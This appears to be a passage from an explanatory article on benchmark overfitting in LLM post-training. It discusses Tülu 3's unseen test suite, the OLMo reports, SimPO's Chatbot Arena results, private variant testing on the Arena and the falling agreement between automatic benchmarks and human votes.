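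The unseen tests differ in both format and content from the tests they are paired with. Lambert and colleagues designed them separately and wrote prompts closer to ordinary use, with clear instructions instead of worked examples. GPQA has very hard science questions, AGIEval has questions from admission exams, DeepMind Mathematics covers 56 kinds of problem, and BigCodeBench has 148 hard programming tasks. The team wrote IFEval-OOD itself, imitating IFEval but using 52 new constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji.

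The table shows how scores changed from SFT to DPO.

| Development test / unseen test | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU / GPQA | 65.9 → 68.7 | 31.9 → 31.2 | 78.9 → 83.3 | 43.3 → 48.0 |
| BigBench-Hard / AGIEval | 67.9 → 65.8 | 56.2 → 61.8 | 82.7 → 81.8 | 73.2 → 75.0 |
| MATH / DeepMind Mathematics | 31.5 → 42.0 | 32.3 → 33.0 | 53.7 → 62.3 | 49.7 → 49.4 |
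| HumanEval / BigCodeBench | 86.2 → 83.9 | 11.5 → 9.5 | 92.9 → 92.4 | 12.2 → 23.0 |
| IFEval / IFEval-OOD | 72.8 → 81.1 | 17.6 → 23.9 | 82.1 → 82.6 | 26.8 → 26.4 |
| Average | 64.9 → 68.3 | 29.9 → 31.9 | 78.1 → 80.5 | 41.0 → 44.4 |

On average, DPO's gains carried over to the unseen tests. The 8B model gained 3.4 points on the development tests and 2.0 on the unseen ones, while the 70B model gained 2.4 and 3.3 respectively. Lambert and colleagues conclude that their training pipeline generalises well.

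Development and unseen gains match less closely for individual skills. Across the ten pairs, the correlation between the two gains is about −0.1. Ten pairs are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but a large gain on a development test clearly did not guarantee a gain on its unseen partner. The 70B average also depends heavily on BigCodeBench, where the model went from 18 solved tasks to 34. Without the coding pair, the 70B model gained less than half as much on the unseen tests as on the development tests.

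Gains carried over least in mathematics. DPO raised the MATH score by 10.5 points at 8B and 8.6 at 70B, but the score on the unseen test, DeepMind Mathematics, hardly moved. Lambert and colleagues say that their choices overfitted to MATH to some extent, and they suspect the answer format. MATH often expects answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. The trained models also used LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics, where it interfered with their reasoning and made the software miss their answers. If so, the models may have learned some mathematics that DeepMind Mathematics did not measure.

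### Finding the choice that overfitted

A held-out suite is more informative when a team also uses it to test individual decisions. Lambert and colleagues trained SFT models with parts of the data removed and scored them on both suites. Removing the mathematics data lowered the MATH score by 8.0 points and the DeepMind Mathematics score by 9.0, so that data's benefit was not specific to MATH.

Removing the synthetic "persona" data, which included practice in following precise instructions, lowered the IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6 but left the IFEval-OOD score almost unchanged (17.6 before, 18.0 after). The data therefore added 19 points on the development test but nothing on new constraints of the same kind. At 8B, DPO improved instruction following on both tests, by 8.3 points on IFEval and 6.3 on IFEval-OOD.

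This comparison is better evidence of overfitting than the low scores on IFEval-OOD. The finished 8B model scored 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on IFEval-OOD, and other developers' models showed similar gaps. Lambert and colleagues take this as a sign that models generally overfit to IFEval. But IFEval-OOD may be a harder test, like the rebuilt ImageNet test, since one of its constraints requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

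The comparison with Meta's own chat models also changed on the unseen suite. The development averages below leave out safety, which the unseen suite does not cover.

| Model | Development average | Unseen average |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 63.2 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 61.8 | 36.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 75.1 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 73.9 | 51.3 |

At both sizes, Tülu 3 led Llama on the development tests but trailed it on the unseen ones. At 70B, its whole lead on the development tests came from AlpacaEval 2, where it scored 49.8 to Llama's 33.4. On HREF, the judged test in the unseen suite, Llama scored 45.6 to Tülu 3's 42.3.

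Lambert and colleagues call the models' results on the unseen tests comparable and note that Meta may have used some of these tests during development. HREF might also favour Llama, since its judge for most tasks is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They chose this judge because it agreed best with human raters, and their scoring procedure matched the human majority 69.4% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. The reversal is still a reason not to assume that a small lead on a development suite means a model is better in general.

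### What the OLMo reports kept

The Allen Institute for AI, which led the work on Tülu 3, continued the practice mainly for base models, which have not yet had any chat training. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) held out four tests and urged other developers to declare which tests they had monitored. They found that gains on the development tests "largely translate" to the held-out suite.

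The scores support this. From the previous 7B model to OLMo 2 7B, scores on the six development tests rose by an average of 8.0 points. Held-out scores rose by 6.5 points on AGIEval, 8.9 on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 19.2 on the trivia test TriviaQA and 39.8 on GSM8K. The GSM8K gain is the least convincing. After noticing that the model was weak at mathematics, the team used 200 of the test problems to guide development and reported results on the other 1,119. It also trained the model on GSM8K's official training problems, so the model had practised on similar problems even where the test problems themselves were new.

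For the OLMo 2 chat models, Walsh and colleagues reported scores on Tülu 3's development suite but none on held-out tests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes the successor models, also has no held-out section in its main chat results, although the team held out four tests for the base model and a fifth, HELMET, for handling long texts. GPQA and AGIEval, which were unseen tests for Tülu 3, had joined the suite that guided post-training. The team used that suite and informal questions to the models to choose SFT and DPO checkpoints.

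DPO raised the 32B reasoning model's score from 66.2 to 70.7 on AIME 2025, from 75.8 to 81.9 on LiveCodeBench and from 69.1 to 78.6 on AlpacaEval 2. Its IFEval score fell from 83.9 to 80.6. The team chose among learning rates and dataset sizes using these same tests, so the gains may be partly due to selection. Selection alone is unlikely to explain the six-point gain on LiveCodeBench, but a held-out coding test would have given a fairer estimate of the improvement.

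On texts of 8,000 tokens or more, Olmo 3 7B led Apertus 8B, another fully open model, by 8 to 10 points on RULER, the development test. That lead largely disappeared on HELMET, the held-out test, where the two models were within half a point of each other at three of four lengths. Olmo 3 32B, however, clearly led Apertus 70B on both tests. RULER and HELMET overlap slightly, which would tend to make their results agree.

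Published held-out scores can inform decisions in the next project. Each generation of models therefore needs new held-out tests, or at least new questions.

### SimPO's Gemma model before human voters

Public votes are another kind of test, because users keep asking new questions and no language model judges the answers. Meng and colleagues entered their Gemma 2 SimPO model in Chatbot Arena. As of September 16, 2024, it ranked 25th, the highest of any model with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while the starting model ranked 36th.

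The votes confirm that people liked the new model's answers better than the old one's. They don't show that SimPO was better than DPO, because the comparison is with the starting model. They also give little support to the order of models on AlpacaEval 2, where the scores were:

| Model | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B with SimPO | 72.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 55.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, starting model | 51.1 |
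| Llama 3 8B with SimPO | 44.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.5 |

The SimPO model ranked 25th in the Arena, although its 17-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval would suggest a place near the top. One explanation is that SimPO made the model's answers better suited to the AlpacaEval judge than to human voters.

Lambert and colleagues tested the same pair of Gemma models while preparing their unseen suite, using two prompt formats for each of three tests. SimPO changed scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and DeepMind Mathematics by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, and on each test one prompt format showed a gain and the other a loss. The model gained 21 points on AlpacaEval 2 and rose 11 places in the ranking by human votes, but showed no measurable change in science or mathematics. These results are consistent with a real but narrow improvement, probably smaller than the AlpacaEval 2 gain suggests.

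### Private testing in the Arena

Developers can also fit their models to live votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million Arena comparisons and 243 models. They found that some companies tested many anonymous variants and could choose which result to publish. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4 in spring 2025, and 16 more on the Arena's image leaderboard. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

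Arena scores come from a Bradley-Terry model, on a scale where a lead of 50 points corresponds to winning 57% of comparisons.

To measure the benefit of several entries, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of the model Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals of about ±21 points imply a standard error of 11 for each score. The 17-point gap is therefore only 1.1 times the standard error of the difference, and chance alone would often produce a gap this large. With the same error, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average, and the best of three about 9 points too high.

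Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point difference is 2.2 standard errors, so some of it is probably real. If so, picking the better version is ordinary product development, and only the part of its score due to luck is misleading.

The same distinction applies to a simulation in which testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. (The paper's own summary gives a different figure, 100 points from ten variants.) A gain of 50 points from 20 tries implies a standard deviation of about 27 between the variants' scores. If 11 of that were noise, the real share of the gain would be

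$$\frac{27^2 - 11^2}{27^2} \approx 0.83$$

or about 42 points. The winner would truly please Arena voters more than a typical variant, and its score would be about 8 points too high. But a rival limited to one entry would lack this way of finding its best version, so the ranking would still say less about the methods behind the two models.

The Arena's operators denied the charge of unfairness, saying that any developer could submit more models for testing. But Singh and colleagues saw no private variants from academic laboratories, and suspect that only some developers knew about the option. They propose that the Arena permanently publish every variant's score, which would let readers correct for selection. They also propose limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time, which would reduce the selection.

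A leaderboard score can belong to a different model from the one released, which is a more serious problem than a lucky score because no statistical correction can fix it. Meta publicised a second place in the Arena for Llama 4 Maverick, but it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when it entered the Arena. The operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their policy.

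### Training on the Arena's questions

New questions protect a leaderboard only if they differ from the old ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases. The Arena's users also favour some subjects over others. One released sample of 33,000 conversations includes dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an analysis of private evaluation, warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the Arena.

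Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures to see how much a developer could gain from the Arena's data. They compared the fine-tuned versions with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly, which Singh and colleagues read as a sign of possible overfitting to the Arena. The result shows that the gain was narrow, but MMLU is a poor test of general conversational ability. Arena data may have helped simply because it contains realistic chats. A fourth mixture, with the same amount of chat data from another source, would have shown how much of the gain was specific to the Arena.

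### Why automatic benchmarks now agree less with voters

Developers use AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard largely because both once ranked models almost exactly as Arena voters did. When the benchmarks were new, their creators reported correlations with Arena rankings of about 0.98 for AlpacaEval 2 and 0.986 for Arena-Hard. In the 2025 comparison by Liu and colleagues, the correlations were 0.746 and 0.905. With 23 models, the approximate 95% intervals are 0.48 to 0.89 and 0.79 to 0.96, so chance in which models were included is unlikely to explain the whole decline. The exact size of the decline is uncertain because the old and new figures come from different models and may use different statistics.

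Benchmark rankings may differ from the voters' ranking partly because some developers overfit their models to a benchmark more than others do. SimPO's Gemma model is consistent with this explanation. But IFEval agreed with the votes at least as well as Arena-Hard did, even though Lambert and colleagues found signs that models in general had overfitted to IFEval. When every developer overfits to a similar degree, all the scores rise and the ranking can stay the same.

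Stronger models would weaken the correlation even if nobody tuned on the benchmark. Because AlpacaEval 2's baseline stays the same, win rates cluster near the top as models improve. Suppose one model's odds of winning are 1.5 times another's. If the weaker model wins 50% of its comparisons, the stronger one wins 60%, a gap of 10 points. If the weaker one wins 90%, the stronger one wins 93.1%, a gap of 3.1 points. The standard error also shrinks near the top, but by less, so the benchmark separates the two models about half as well. The judge may also be less accurate on answers from models more capable than itself.

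The voters' ranking has changed as well. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, while the prompts in the older benchmarks stayed fixed. Liu and colleagues also compared the benchmarks with a ranking adjusted for style. A judge that gives higher scores to polished formatting will match that ranking less well. Retiring models can distort the ranking further. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, removing one of four models halfway through a shift in the mix of tasks changed the order of the others.

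Changes in the voting can't be the whole explanation, because IFEval still agrees closely with the votes. Agreement fell much more for AlpacaEval 2 than for Arena-Hard, which suggests problems with AlpacaEval 2 itself, such as its easier prompts and its vulnerability to tuning. To separate the causes, researchers could recalculate the correlations for the original models with current votes, and then for current models with English votes only. A high correlation in the first test would suggest that the newer models caused the decline, and an improvement in the second would suggest that the changed mix of languages did.

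### Replacing the prompts or the task

Benchmark developers have responded by replacing old material. Arena-Hard 2.0 has new prompts, which remove any advantage a model gained from fitting the old ones, and a stronger baseline, which leaves room for scores to rise. However, a model can still exploit the judge. LiveBench avoids that problem by checking answers against a key, and its developers regularly add questions based on recent material, but it leaves out the open-ended requests that people use judged benchmarks to test.

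Liu and colleagues propose a benchmark, AlignEval, that tests how well a model judges other models' answers instead of grading its own. They base this approach on an experiment with 15 models and GPT-4o as the reference judge. Models that agreed more closely with GPT-4o's verdicts also tended to write answers that GPT-4o preferred, with a rank correlation of 0.97 on Arena-Hard prompts and 0.84 on AlpacaEval prompts. Combined with IFEval, AlignEval reached a correlation of 0.94 with the Arena's ranking of 23 models.

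AlignEval may still be unsuitable for comparing DPO with SimPO. Preference optimisation trains a model to write preferred answers, and it could succeed without changing how well the model judges answers. A real improvement might then not show up in AlignEval scores.

Arena-Hard 2.0 would be a useful test of SimPO against DPO because its prompts are newer than the 2024 models, so nobody can have tuned the models on them. Both models might lose almost every comparison with the o3-mini baseline, which would leave little difference to measure. Using the DPO model as the baseline would avoid this and show whether SimPO's lead holds on the new prompts.
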